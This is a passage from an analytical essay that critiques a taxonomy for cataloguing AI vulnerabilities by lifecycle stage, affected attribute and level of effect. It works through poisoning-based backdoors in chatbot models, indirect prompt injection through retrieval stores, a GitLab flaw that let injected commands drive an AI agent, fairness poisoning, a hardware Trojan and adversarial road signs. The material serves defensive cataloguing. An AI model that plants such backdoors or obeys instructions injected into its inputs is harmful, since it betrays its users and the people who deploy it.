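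Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor's success, which depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. So an attacker has at least two opportunities to poison the data within the single phase that Pispa and Halunen call training. Different people may supply the data at each point, since pre-training text comes largely from the public web and fine-tuning examples often come from contractors.

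These were simple backdoors, and Anthropic describes the behaviours they triggered as low-stakes. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the further training developers normally do before releasing a chatbot. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had distributed the poisoned examples. The study is good evidence that planting a backdoor can take little effort, but weaker evidence of how many would still work in a finished product.

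The backdoor is introduced in training and takes effect in deployment, and the attacker is involved in both. The developer could detect the attack before training by filtering the data, though it is hard to find 250 documents in a collection of 260 billion tokens. A search for hidden triggers could also detect the backdoor after training, but ordinary tests can easily miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger. To repair the model, a developer could remove the documents and retrain, or try further training on clean data. A company that only runs the model can do neither, but it can block the trigger if it learns what the trigger is. The label "training" would identify where the flaw came from, but this company has no access to that part of the pipeline.

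### A false document in a searchable store

Many companies connect a language model to a store of documents. When a user asks a question, the application finds the most relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. NIST gives the example of a financial assistant that looks up the quarterly results of a company called ACME. An attacker who could add a document with a false profit figure to the store might get the assistant to repeat that figure to investors. If the document also contained instructions to the model, the attack would be what NIST calls indirect prompt injection.

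The attacker has changed none of the model's parameters, and the same model connected to a clean store would give the right answer. "Training" is therefore the wrong label, even though people sometimes call this attack poisoning too. Pispa and Halunen don't discuss such stores, but they would presumably label the attack "deployment", because they include in that stage any sabotage through channels available while the system is in use.

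That is a reasonable account of when the attacker acts, although an attacker might also plant the document before release, while the company is still filling the store. When the vulnerability was introduced depends on what one takes the vulnerability to be. The false document is the attack, but if the vulnerability is that outsiders can add documents unchecked, it probably arose in development, when somebody designed the store's access controls. The effect may come months later, when a user asks about ACME.

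Someone can detect the attack by checking the document's source when it arrives, or a user may notice the wrong figure later. The company can delete the document without retraining anything, which makes repair unusually easy in one respect. It also has to fix the access controls, or the attacker can add another document.

### A system that keeps learning after release

Some systems continue to learn from the inputs they receive in use. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. In another case that NIST cites, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, and caused it to misclassify that family. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a third example. All these attackers acted after the systems were first released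 and relied on them to update themselves.

NIST defines poisoning as an attack on the training stage. This definition still fits the spam filter because the filter keeps training while it is in use, but it means that training and deployment are no longer separate periods. Pispa and Halunen's phases overlap in the same way. The filter would fall under deployment by their example of drift through continuous learning, and under training by their example of poisoned training sets, since its training set includes the emails that people send it.

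Arguably the flaw entered earlier, when the designers decided that the filter should learn from messages nobody had checked. The effect appears after an update, once the filter has learned from enough bad examples. The operator can compare the statistical properties of new inputs with those of the original training data, which ENISA recommends for noticing drift, possibly before the outputs get much worse. Drift does not always indicate an attack, since it also occurs when a sensor slowly loses resolution. The operator could restore an earlier version of the filter and pause the updates, but a lasting repair would probably require changing how the filter selects its training examples.

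Here are the answers for all four cases, in Pispa and Halunen's phases.

| Case | Introduction | Attack | Effect | Detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model reused by a second company | Training for the first maker; development for the second | Before the second company downloads it | Deployment | Development, by testing before adoption | Development, by replacing the model |
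| Backdoor in the training data | Training | Before or during training, then in deployment | Deployment | Before training, by filtering; after it, by searching for triggers | Training, by relearning; deployment, by blocking the trigger |
| False document in a store | Development, if the flaw is in the access controls | Usually deployment | Deployment | Deployment, when the document arrives or an answer is wrong | Deployment for the document; development for the controls |
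| System that keeps learning | Development for the design; deployment for the bad updates | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment, by monitoring inputs | Deployment, by restoring an old version; development for the design |

### Giving one vulnerability several stages

A vulnerability can carry more than one label. Pispa and Halunen don't forbid it, and "training and deployment" describes a backdoor better than either label alone.

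The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledges in its assessment that some vulnerabilities span several lifecycle phases, but it chose not to record this because the judgments could be subjective. This keeps each list short, but someone responsible for a deployed system who reads only the deployment list will find nothing about adversarial examples. Some overlap also remains, because the assessment has separate entries for poor logging under design and under maintenance.

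If cataloguers allow several labels on one record, they need to say whether the attacker needs access at every labelled stage or only one of them. A backdoor attack and the poisoning of a spam filter that keeps learning could both be labelled "training" and "deployment". The backdoor attacker needs access at both stages, so a defender can stop the attack by either keeping the poisoned documents out or blocking the trigger. The spam filter's attacker can poison either the original training set or a later update, so a defender has to protect both.

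The label also stops narrowing anything down. In a database of 300 vulnerabilities, with 100 in each phase and one label each, an engineer responsible for training could set 200 aside. If each vulnerability were labelled with every stage connected to it, the engineer might not be able to set any aside. All four cases above are connected with deployment, if only because that is when the harm occurs. ENISA lists the disclosure of personal information as a threat at all stages of the lifecycle, which is true but doesn't help an engineer decide where to start.

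Separate fields for introduction and attack would keep most of what is useful. The backdoor's record would list training as the phase of introduction and both phases for the attack, with a note that the attacker needs both. The altered stop sign's record would list training for introduction and deployment for attack, which would remove the department's apparent disagreement with Pispa and Halunen. Detection and repair belong in the advice to users because they depend on what each user can inspect or change, and will shift as tools improve.

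The person reporting a vulnerability may not have the facts needed to fill in even two fields. If a company finds that a downloaded model writes gibberish after a certain phrase, it can record when the trigger works. But it may not be able to tell whether someone poisoned the pre-training text, bribed a contractor during fine-tuning, or altered the parameters just before uploading the file.

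## Accuracy, fairness, reliability, robustness and the other affected attributes

The second label describes damage, which a company can often see even when it can't tell how a flaw got into its model. Pispa and Halunen use seven attributes: accuracy, fairness, privacy, reliability, resiliency, robustness and safety. They adapted these from a list of eleven that Polemi and Praça compiled for ENISA in *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023). NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) contains a comparable American list. It is a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising.

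Polemi and Praça sort the attributes into three classes, which they credit to NIST. Designers can directly control technical attributes such as accuracy, reliability and robustness, and measure them with standard tests. Socio-technical attributes such as safety and privacy depend on how people use the system. Fairness is a "guiding principle", a matter of wider social values. The classes presumably come from an earlier NIST draft, because the published NIST chapter calls all the characteristics socio-technical. The classes are still useful because they separate what an engineer can test in a laboratory from what depends on who uses the system and for what.

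### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is how well a model's predictions match reality, usually measured as the share of test cases it gets right. Pispa and Halunen say a vulnerability mainly affects accuracy when the model no longer reflects cause and effect in the world, for instance because of improper training or distorted sensor readings.

NIST's definition of accuracy allows results to be compared with "values accepted as being true", which matters because the people who supply those values can be wrong. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) tested the effect of such errors on models that classify breast density from mammograms. The study simulated systematic mislabelling of images from some groups, including groups defined by the manufacturer of the imaging machine. When the errors affected the larger manufacturer group, the model's true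 positive rate for that group (the share of real positives it detects) was 0.898 with correct labels in the validation set, the data that developers hold back to check and tune a model, and 0.518 with biased labels there. An accuracy figure can therefore depend heavily on the data used to check a model, as well as on the data used to train it.

Pispa and Halunen define reliability as producing similar results for similar inputs, within statistical error. A vulnerability damages it by adding random noise, or by creating obscure edge cases in which the output suddenly flips. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measures the first kind of damage by self-consistency, which is how often the model makes the same prediction when given the same input twice.

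Two loan models can have the same accuracy but different reliability. Suppose each classifies 90% of applicants correctly. The first makes the same mistakes on every run, so its self-consistency, the probability that two runs agree about an applicant, is 100%. The second has an independent 90% chance of being right about each applicant on each run, so its self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. An applicant rejected by the second model could apply again and might be accepted. If an attacker poisons the first model so that it rejects more good applicants, and the same ones every time, the attack reduces its accuracy but not its reliability.

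NIST would probably disagree about that last case, because it defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. A model that consistently rejects creditworthy people does not perform as required. Two cataloguers could therefore agree on every fact about the attack and still fill in the reliability field differently.

### Robustness and resiliency

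Pispa and Halunen define robustness as the ability to function at a minimum acceptable level even under attack, and resiliency as the ability to function even under attack and return to normal afterwards. The only clear difference between the two definitions is that resiliency includes recovery.

Pispa and Halunen created most of the overlap between robustness and resiliency when they adapted the ENISA list. Polemi and Praça call a system robust if it maintains an agreed minimum level of performance under any circumstances, including ones with no attacker, such as fog in front of a camera. They call a system resilient if it limits the impact of an attack, restores safe operation and comes out "hardened". Pispa and Halunen narrowed robustness to attacks, which brought it much closer to resiliency.

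The two terms are still worth keeping apart. Robustness can refer to how far performance falls, and resiliency to how long recovery takes. If a bank's chatbot stops answering when attackers flood it with requests, but works normally a minute after the flood ends, it is resilient but not robust. A poisoned spam filter might be robust but not resilient if it still catches enough spam to meet its owner's minimum but needs a month of cleaning and retraining. Pispa and Halunen list only robustness for the malicious chip they classify, but by this standard it should also count against resiliency, since the owner would presumably have to replace hardware.

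Researchers usually use yet another meaning of robustness when they measure it. *Landseer* (2026), a study of defences for machine learning, uses the percentage of adversarial examples that a model classifies correctly. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* starts with cases that the model classified correctly and calculates the evasion rate, which is the share of predictions that change when an attacker alters the input. It then subtracts the rate for random changes of the same maximum size. If an attacker's alterations changed 40% of predictions and random ones changed 10%, the 30-point difference would show how much the attacker gained by choosing the alterations carefully. Resiliency, for which recovery time is the obvious measure, is harder to test because someone has to attack a whole system and then repair it.

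Neither of the two robustness measures would detect the denial-of-service attack that Pispa and Halunen give as their main example of a robustness problem. Pispa and Halunen also label the altered road signs as damaging accuracy and safety but not robustness, although the researchers' tests are meant for altered inputs. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses "robustness attack" for poisoning that doesn't affect a model's normal performance but makes the model easier to fool later. The designers of a database with a "robustness" field would have to specify which of these meanings it uses.

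### Privacy

Pispa and Halunen use privacy broadly. It covers the personal data of people who use the system or are subject to its decisions, and also unpublished details of the system itself, such as model weights (the learned parameters), training data and usage records. NIST uses the term for norms and practices that protect human autonomy, identity and dignity, and treats model theft as a security concern. Pispa and Halunen removed security from their list of attributes, so they have to classify model theft under another one. They would call the copying of a model that forecasts wheat prices a privacy problem, even if no person's privacy suffered.

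A membership inference attack is one way to measure privacy. The attacker takes a record, such as a patient's file, and tries to tell from the model's answers whether it was in the training data. If half the records in the test came from the training data, random guessing is right 50% of the time, and a success rate well above that indicates a leak.

Another way is to limit the leak in advance. Differential privacy adds random noise during training or to the outputs, so that any one person's record makes little difference to the result. Its privacy budget, ε, is a limit on that difference:

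P[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ R]

Here M is the noisy procedure, D and D′ are two data sets that differ by one record, and R is any set of possible results. With ε = 0.1, including a patient's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. With ε = 5, it could raise it 148-fold, which is a weak guarantee. The budget limits what any attacker can learn about one record, whereas a failed membership attack shows only that one method didn't work. As NIST points out, noise can also reduce accuracy, particularly when data are sparse, so protecting one attribute may damage another.

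### Safety

Safety means preventing harm to people, the environment or society, and NIST adds property to that list. Pispa and Halunen expect safety vulnerabilities to work mostly by disabling interlocks, the built-in limits that stop a system from doing something dangerous. This leaves out many harms. For example, a diagnostic model may have no interlocks, but a patient can still come to harm because an attacker made its answers worse.

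An engineer can test accuracy or self-consistency on a model alone, but safety depends on how the model's output is used. A classifier that misreads one road sign in a hundred does no harm when it sorts holiday photographs, but the same error rate could kill someone in a car that doesn't also check a map.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), an audit of models that read medical images, acknowledges that its measures do not capture clinical consequences. Missing a malignant lesion is far worse than raising a false alarm. Changing a model could narrow the performance gap between patient groups by making it miss more disease, and doctors might rightly refuse to use the changed model.

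So someone writing a record about a general-purpose model can hardly state whether safety is at risk without naming an application. The company that runs that application may be the only one able to fill in the safety field.

### Fairness, and an invented loan model

Pispa and Halunen define a fair system as one that bases its decisions on evidence, without biases or other limitations that someone introduced, intentionally or not. They add that fairness vulnerabilities introduce bias in a way hidden from users. It is unclear why the bias has to be hidden, since an openly biased system would also be unfair. NIST warns that ideas of fairness vary between cultures and applications, and that a system with balanced results across demographic groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities.

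*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) uses two common measures for yes-or-no decisions. Let S be the applicant's group (1 or 0), Ŷ the model's decision (1 for approval), and Y the true outcome (1 for someone who would repay).

Statistical parity difference = |P(Ŷ=1 | S=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | S=0)|

Equalized odds difference = the larger, for y = 0 and y = 1, of |P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, S=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, S=0)|

The first compares approval rates regardless of who would repay. The second compares them separately among people who would repay and people who would not, and takes the larger gap.

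Suppose a bank tests a loan model on 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and half of each group would repay. The model predicts correctly for 450 people in each group, or 90%. Then someone poisons the training data, and the retrained model predicts correctly for 460 people in group A (92%) and 420 in group B (84%). Overall accuracy has fallen from 90% to 88% (880 of 1,000 people), while the gap between the groups has grown from 0 to 8 percentage points.

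Which attributes count as damaged by the attack depends on the cataloguer's threshold. A cataloguer who records an attribute when its measure worsens by at least 5 points would record fairness but not accuracy. With a threshold of 1 point, the cataloguer would record both, and with a threshold of 10 points, neither.

The choice of measure matters just as much, because the accuracy figures don't show which mistakes the model makes. Suppose it originally made as many wrongful approvals as wrongful rejections in each group, and still does in group A. The 80 mistakes in group B might also be evenly split, or they might all be wrongful rejections.

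| Measure, in points | Before the attack | After, with group B's mistakes divided equally | After, with only wrongful rejections in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90 | 88 | 88 |
| Accuracy gap between groups | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Statistical parity difference | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Equalized odds difference | 0 | 8 | 24 |

In the middle case, the model approves half of each group, so someone who checked only approval rates would find nothing wrong. In the last case, it approves 250 people in group A and 170 in group B, and all three fairness measures show the damage.

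The size of the groups also affects the result. If group B made up only 50 of the 1,000 applicants and each group's rates stayed the same, overall accuracy would rise from 90% to 91.6%. A bank that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the poisoned model was an improvement.

NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment, which is reasonable for a company assessing its own system. A public database needs at least a common convention or the numbers themselves, and Pispa and Halunen provide neither. Their definitions mostly describe what a vulnerability "mainly" affects, but they gave the malicious chip four labels (accuracy, fairness, reliability and robustness) on the grounds that the attack can compromise them all. If possible damage is enough to justify a label, it's hard to see why they left out safety, since the chip could be in a car.

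### Experiments on fairness and accuracy together

Chan and Tong designed a poisoning attack to make a model as unfair as possible while keeping it accurate enough that its owner would still use it. The most unfair classifier approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so both measures of unfairness equal 1.

The attacker first trains a stand-in model and looks for real records on which its predictions break this pattern, such as that of a member of the disadvantaged group whom it would approve. The attacker adds copies of these records to the training data, relabelled to fit the pattern, then retrains the stand-in and repeats the process until the limit on poisoned records is reached. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each piece of information about a person as independent evidence, Chan and Tong prove that enough suitably built records will always produce the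 most unfair result.

They tested the attack on three standard data sets: 800 German credit records, 1,500 records on drug use, and 5,771 COMPAS records on reoffending. Gender was the protected attribute. They trained four kinds of model on 80% of each data set and tested them on the rest. They also ran two older attacks for comparison and generated 100 candidate sets of poisoned records for each attack. For the new attack, they used the set with the best trade-off between unfairness and accuracy. For the older ones, they used either the set that left the model most accurate or the set that left it most unfair. The table gives some of the changes when the attacker added as many poisoned records as there were original ones.

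| Data, model and attack | Change in accuracy, in points | Change in statistical parity difference | Change in equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression, new attack | −23.5 | +78.2 | +82.8 |
| Drug use, decision tree, new attack | −20.5 | +57.5 | +72.9 |
| COMPAS, nearest neighbours, new attack | −4.4 | +11.4 | +15.9 |
| German credit, decision tree, older attack | −10.0 | −4.1 | +21.4 |

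The new attack damages fairness. In four of the twelve combinations of data and model, it pushed the equalized odds difference to its maximum of 1, which the older attacks never did. It is less convincing as a hidden attack. Chan and Tong write in their abstract that the loss of accuracy is often comparable to that of other methods or only slightly worse, but at this dose, with half the training data poisoned, accuracy fell by at least 18 points in eleven of the twelve combinations. A bank would probably notice the attack, and a cataloguer would have to record accuracy as well as fairness under almost any threshold.

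The last row of the table is a real case of the problem in the loan example. The older attack relabels and copies randomly chosen records. Even when the set was chosen for unfairness, the attack made the German credit model slightly fairer by one measure and much less fair by the other. If a record listed only "fairness", a reader could not tell which measure had improved and which had worsened.

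Other researchers report attacks with much less effect on accuracy. *Fairis* (2026), which proposes a defence for federated learning, describes one that puts bias into redundant parts of a model while maintaining its overall accuracy. It also describes one that increased the disparity between groups by up to 90%. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes Un-Fair Trojan, a backdoor that makes a model's decisions much more unequal when a trigger is present, without reducing overall accuracy. These are short second-hand summaries, so they are better evidence that such attacks exist than of how well they would work against a real bank.

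Any backdoor raises a similar question about accuracy, because whether it damages accuracy depends on which inputs one counts. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares two poisoning attacks on three simple classifiers of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For the backdoor attack, it reports accuracy on clean images separately from the attack success rate, which is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class once they carry the trigger. A backdoor could have a success rate near 100% and leave accuracy on clean images unchanged.

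Repairing one attribute can also damage another. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) examined defences that remove suspicious examples from training data and found that they also remove legitimate examples from under-represented groups, which makes the model less fair. Conversely, methods that give more weight to minority groups also gave more weight to poisoned examples. A company that fixed a poisoning problem by removing suspicious examples might need to report a new fairness problem.

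### The four attributes left out

Pispa and Halunen dropped accountability, explainability, security and transparency from the ENISA list because they thought any vulnerability would damage all four. Their reasoning is sound for security, because every security vulnerability affects security by definition and labelling it that way adds no information.

The argument is weaker for explainability. Polemi and Praça write that a system with a vulnerability does not function as intended, "so it cannot be explained". But a vulnerable system may work as intended until someone attacks it, and engineers can often explain an attack afterwards. If a model repeats a patient's record because it memorised the training data, the explanation is fairly simple. Polemi and Praça define explainability as describing a decision in a way a person can understand, and most vulnerabilities do not prevent that.

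Some vulnerabilities could damage explanations and nothing else. Suppose a bank's system gives every rejected applicant a reason, and an intruder alters the part that writes the reasons. It now cites low income when the model relied on the applicant's postcode. The decisions are the same, so accuracy, reliability and the fairness measures don't change, and none of the seven attributes describes what went wrong.

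Accountability has the same problem. According to Pispa and Halunen, any technical vulnerability means the maker can no longer ensure that the system works properly. ENISA defines accountability as the ability of people and organisations to answer for what the system does, so a company can be just as accountable for a flawed product as for a sound one. A flaw that let an intruder erase the record of who approved a decision would damage accountability specifically.

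They argue that a system acting against its creator's intentions cannot be transparent about how it works. But NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. By that definition, a chatbot maker that publishes its test results and tells users about a known flaw is being transparent about a vulnerable system.

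The same reasoning would also remove attributes that Pispa and Halunen kept. Resiliency includes functioning properly under attack, and a successful attack usually shows that a system failed to do so. Privacy might have to be removed too. In its 2020 report, ENISA identified which properties may suffer when a system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. Losing any of the three may harm transparency and explainability, which supports leaving them out, but it may also harm the protection of personal data. ENISA links accountability only to integrity, so on that basis accountability would be one of the more informative labels.

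A better test would be whether a vulnerability damages an attribute directly and noticeably. This test would still exclude security, but it would allow the other three attributes to stay for the few cases that need them.

### Comparison with confidentiality, integrity and availability

The ENISA framework treats confidentiality, integrity and availability as part of security, so Pispa and Halunen removed them when they removed security. According to *ENISA identifies gaps in approaches to the cybersecurity of AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023), ENISA distinguishes a "narrow" view of AI cybersecurity, covering those three properties, from a "broad" view that also includes trustworthiness features such as accuracy and robustness. The three properties overlap with the seven attributes in Pispa and Halunen's list. Most losses of confidentiality would count as privacy problems, an outage would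 count against robustness, and losses of integrity could go under almost any of the seven.

The main weakness of the older vocabulary for AI is that "integrity" covers both lost accuracy and unfairness. If poisoning had lowered the loan model's accuracy by 2 points in each group, the affected property would be recorded as integrity, just as it would if the poisoning had harmed only group B. CVSS, the severity standard, also scores impact by confidentiality, integrity and availability. ENISA's 2020 report does not list fairness among its security properties, although it mentions biased input data as a breach of integrity that can lead a system to misclassify people and deny them services.

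Tuovinen and Halunen suggest a reason for this gap. The organisation that runs a system traditionally uses the three properties to protect its own assets, and a rejected applicant is not one of the bank's assets. Guidelines on AI ethics, however, treat security as something the organisation owes to the people its system affects. They conclude that security is necessary for most other ethical principles but not sufficient, and they give bias from poisoned data as an example of an attack on fairness.

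The seven attributes also have gaps. The GitLab flaw could have let someone make an AI agent run commands that appeared to come from other users. If those commands exposed private code, the privacy label would fit. If they changed the code, the damage would be a loss of integrity, which none of the seven describes exactly. The agent would have followed its instructions accurately and reliably. Calling its permission checks a safety interlock would stretch the word "safety" when nobody is in physical danger. Pispa and Halunen's third label, the level of effect, captures part of what the attributes miss, because it records whether an attacker can act beyond the system's normal bounds.

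A loss of integrity is also much easier to establish. Someone who finds that an intruder has replaced a file can record it the same day, without running the model. To record a loss of fairness, they would need labelled test data and the applicants' group membership, which a bank may be unwilling to share or may never have collected.

A record could use both vocabularies. AVID comes close, since it has separate categories for security, ethics and performance. For the loan model, the entry might record a loss of integrity in the training data and a rise in the equalized odds difference from 0 to 24 points in a test of 1,000 applicants. A bank with a different threshold could then judge the increase for itself.

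## The level of effect, and three worked classifications

For the third label, the level of effect, Pispa and Halunen measure how far a system departs from its creator's intention. They chose intention as the baseline because AI systems normally act on their own, so the owner's lack of direct control does not mean something has gone wrong.

### The seven steps

| Step | What the AI system does | Example |
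|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performs correctly, or other safety controls correct any deviation | None given; the step is for "informational" vulnerabilities that might become exploitable later |
| 2 | Works as intended, but at reduced capacity | Predictions become less accurate, or responses slow down |
| 3 | Does nothing, or becomes unavailable | An attacker overloads the system with requests |
| 4 | Takes unintended, undirected actions within its bounds | A self-driving car behaves erratically, but the attacker can't choose what it does |
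| 5 | Takes unintended, directed actions within its bounds | The attacker makes the car brake or accelerate on command |
| 6 | Takes unintended, undirected actions outside its bounds | A robot flails about, ignoring the normal limits on its joints |
| 7 | Takes unintended, directed actions outside its bounds | The attacker installs software on the machines that run the system |

Steps 1 to 3 describe how much of the normal service is left. Steps 4 to 7 are the four combinations of whether the system stays within its normal bounds and whether the attacker directs it, meaning chooses what it does.

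The two halves of the scale overlap. Step 2 includes reduced accuracy, and step 4 includes a system that wrongly evaluates loan applications without the attacker choosing which ones. But a loan model that has become less accurate also evaluates applications wrongly. Pispa and Halunen may have intended a difference of degree, but they don't say where step 2 ends.

Attackers can also direct an effect more or less precisely. In the invented loan example, the attacker chose to harm group B but couldn't target an individual applicant. At step 5, the attacker can always get "certain" applications approved or rejected, which could mean one person's application or those of everyone in group B.

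A system's bounds can be just as hard to identify. An AI agent may run commands as part of its normal work. If an attacker inserted instructions into such an agent, as the GitLab flaw could have allowed, a cataloguer would have to know what the agent had permission to do before choosing between steps 5 and 7.

A single scale also ranks the combinations. Someone who can decide which loans a bank approves is at step 5, while someone who can make a warehouse robot move erratically is higher, at step 6. The reason for that order is not obvious. Two separate fields, one for bounds and one for direction, would record the same information without ranking the combinations.

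### Counting from zero or from one

Pispa and Halunen write that the scale starts at zero, but they number the steps from 1 to 7, and they then use both ways of counting. Their discussion of severity follows the list, so "level 3" is an attack that disables a car's collision-avoidance system. A few paragraphs later, when they classify the altered road signs, they use "level 3" for undirected action within the system's bounds, which is step 4 in the list. The table gives both readings of every number they assign.

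| Case | Number given | Meaning if the scale starts at one | Meaning if the scale starts at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance system out of action | 3 | Unavailable | Undirected action within bounds |
| Attacker has some control of the infotainment system | 7 | Directed action outside bounds | No such level |
| Malicious chip | 1 or 2 | Correct performance, or reduced capacity | Reduced capacity, or unavailable |
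| Stop sign misread as a speed limit | 3 | Unavailable | Undirected action within bounds |
| Speed limit sign misread as a stop sign | 4 | Undirected action within bounds | Directed action within bounds |

In the road sign example, Pispa and Halunen describe the stop sign's effect as undirected action and then give the number, so the number's meaning is clear. For the chip they give only the numbers, so a reader has to work out whether they thought it might have no effect at all or might make the system useless.

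The slip is easy to correct in a paper, but in a database it would make searches unreliable. An engineer who looked for outages by searching for level 3 would also get entries about cars that behave erratically, and would miss any outages that other contributors had entered as level 2.

### The malicious chip

In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on the Reconfigurable Interconnections*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran convolutional neural networks on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. These networks recognise images by sliding small grids of numbers, called kernels, across a picture, multiplying and adding at each position. An array of small units on the chip does the arithmetic, and switches between the units route the results according to the kernel's size.

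The researchers added a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit that flips the setting of a switch. With a 3 × 3 kernel, for instance, the units work in separate groups. The flipped switch feeds the first group's result, S₁, into the second group, which then produces S₂ + S₁ instead of S₂. The chip computes the wrong sum even though the network's parameters are unchanged.

The researchers tried two triggers. One activates the Trojan whenever the chip uses a particular configuration, and the other activates it when the input image contains a chosen pattern of bits. If the pattern is too short, ordinary images activate the Trojan. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, 99.98% of images activated it with an 8-bit pattern, 5.42% with a 20-bit pattern, and almost none with a 24-bit pattern. The researchers could insert the 20-bit pattern into an image without people easily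 noticing the change. The Trojan increased the chip's use of logic circuits by only 0.27%.

Hou and colleagues tested three networks, one on handwritten digits and two on CIFAR-10. Without the Trojan, the networks classified between 86.82% and 98.21% of images correctly. With the 20-bit image trigger, accuracy was between 72.73% and 86.20%. With the configuration trigger, it was between 8.93% and 10%, which is about as accurate as guessing, since both datasets have ten classes. The abstract reports a degradation of 8.93% to 86.20%, but those figures are the accuracy that remained. The losses ranged from about 12 to 89 percentage points.

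Pispa and Halunen place the chip in the development stage. They list accuracy, fairness, reliability and robustness as the affected attributes because the chip's altered calculations change the system's decisions. Of these four, Hou and colleagues measured only accuracy. They did not compare groups of people or check whether repeated runs agreed, so the other three labels are reasonable guesses about what wrong arithmetic could do.

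The effect rating of "level 1 or 2" fits the results well if the scale starts at zero. The image trigger makes the network perform worse than it should, which is reduced capacity. The configuration trigger makes it perform no better than guessing, and Pispa and Halunen count a system as unavailable when its analysis is too poor for any meaningful decision. If the scale starts at one, the lower level would mean that the system performs correctly, which would make sense only if some other safeguard caught the errors. That is possible, since they say the level depends partly on how the owner uses the network, but the scale more likely starts at zero.

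Either range is probably too narrow. If the network read road signs for a self-driving car, wrong answers could make the car behave erratically, which is step 4 in the list. The image trigger also lets the attacker choose when the network fails, though not which wrong answer it gives, and the scale has no step for control over timing alone. Hou and colleagues mention an earlier Trojan, in a different part of such a chip, that gave precise control over the network's classifications. That could be step 5 in a system that acts on those classifications. So "hardware Trojan" covers several levels, and a record would have to identify the particular circuit and the product containing it.

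### The altered road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for changes to a road sign that would fool a classifier from many distances and angles. Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its errors. Here the researchers left θ alone and adjusted the sign to make the classifier give a wrong label of their choice, y*. They searched for the change δ that minimises:

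λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average of J(f_θ(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

The mask M confines the change to certain parts of the sign, so it can look like graffiti. The first term, with weight λ, keeps the change small, and NPS penalises colours a printer can't reproduce. J is the loss, which is low when the classifier f_θ gives the label y*. The average covers many photographs xᵢ of the sign, and Tᵢ fits the change to the sign's position in each one.

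The researchers trained two classifiers, one on American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs swapped in. The first was 91% accurate on its test set and the second 95.7%. They photographed the altered signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. They also filmed some of the signs with a smartphone on a car moving at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that received the specific label the attacker wanted.

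| Altered sign | Label the attacker wanted | Stationary photographs | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, printed poster | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, graffiti-like stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% | Not reported |
| Stop, abstract stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop, abstract stickers, second classifier | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Right Turn, printed poster | Stop | 73.33% | Not reported |

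The classifiers in these tests did not control the car. The attacker knew their parameters, and the researchers cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With less careful cropping, the abstract stickers made the first classifier give the chosen label 70% of the time and any wrong label 90% of the time. For the second classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%.

Pispa and Halunen label the signs deployment, accuracy and safety. They include safety because a car that ignores traffic rules endangers everyone on the road. They call the effect undirected because a car that misreads a stop sign as a speed limit sign won't necessarily accelerate to that speed. They would call it directed if the attacker made a speed limit sign look like a stop sign, since the car would most likely brake.

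Their caution about the car is sensible, but the attacker closely directed the classifier itself, having picked the wrong label in advance. If the "system" is the classifier, the effect is step 5. If it is the whole car, the level depends on how the car uses the classifier's output, which Eykholt and colleagues didn't test.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) later tested three published methods, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, on four production cars. Without knowing how the cars' software worked, they used stickers meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the car. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in every run, both against the stop-sign function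 of the same car. One of these two used the method of Eykholt and colleagues.

One likely reason for the failures is that three of the four cars kept signs in memory. After detecting a sign for one second, they still had it in memory a minute later, and dropped it only after driving past its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If the attack has an independent chance p of success at each of n moments, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is pⁿ. With p = 84.8% and ten moments, that is only 19%. A false sign needs to work just once, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or 89% over ten moments even if p is only 20%. Real chances would differ, because successive camera images resemble each other and the moments are therefore not independent. Still, making a car see a stop sign that isn't there, which Pispa and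 Halunen put on the higher level, may also be the easier attack. Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide signs on the cars.

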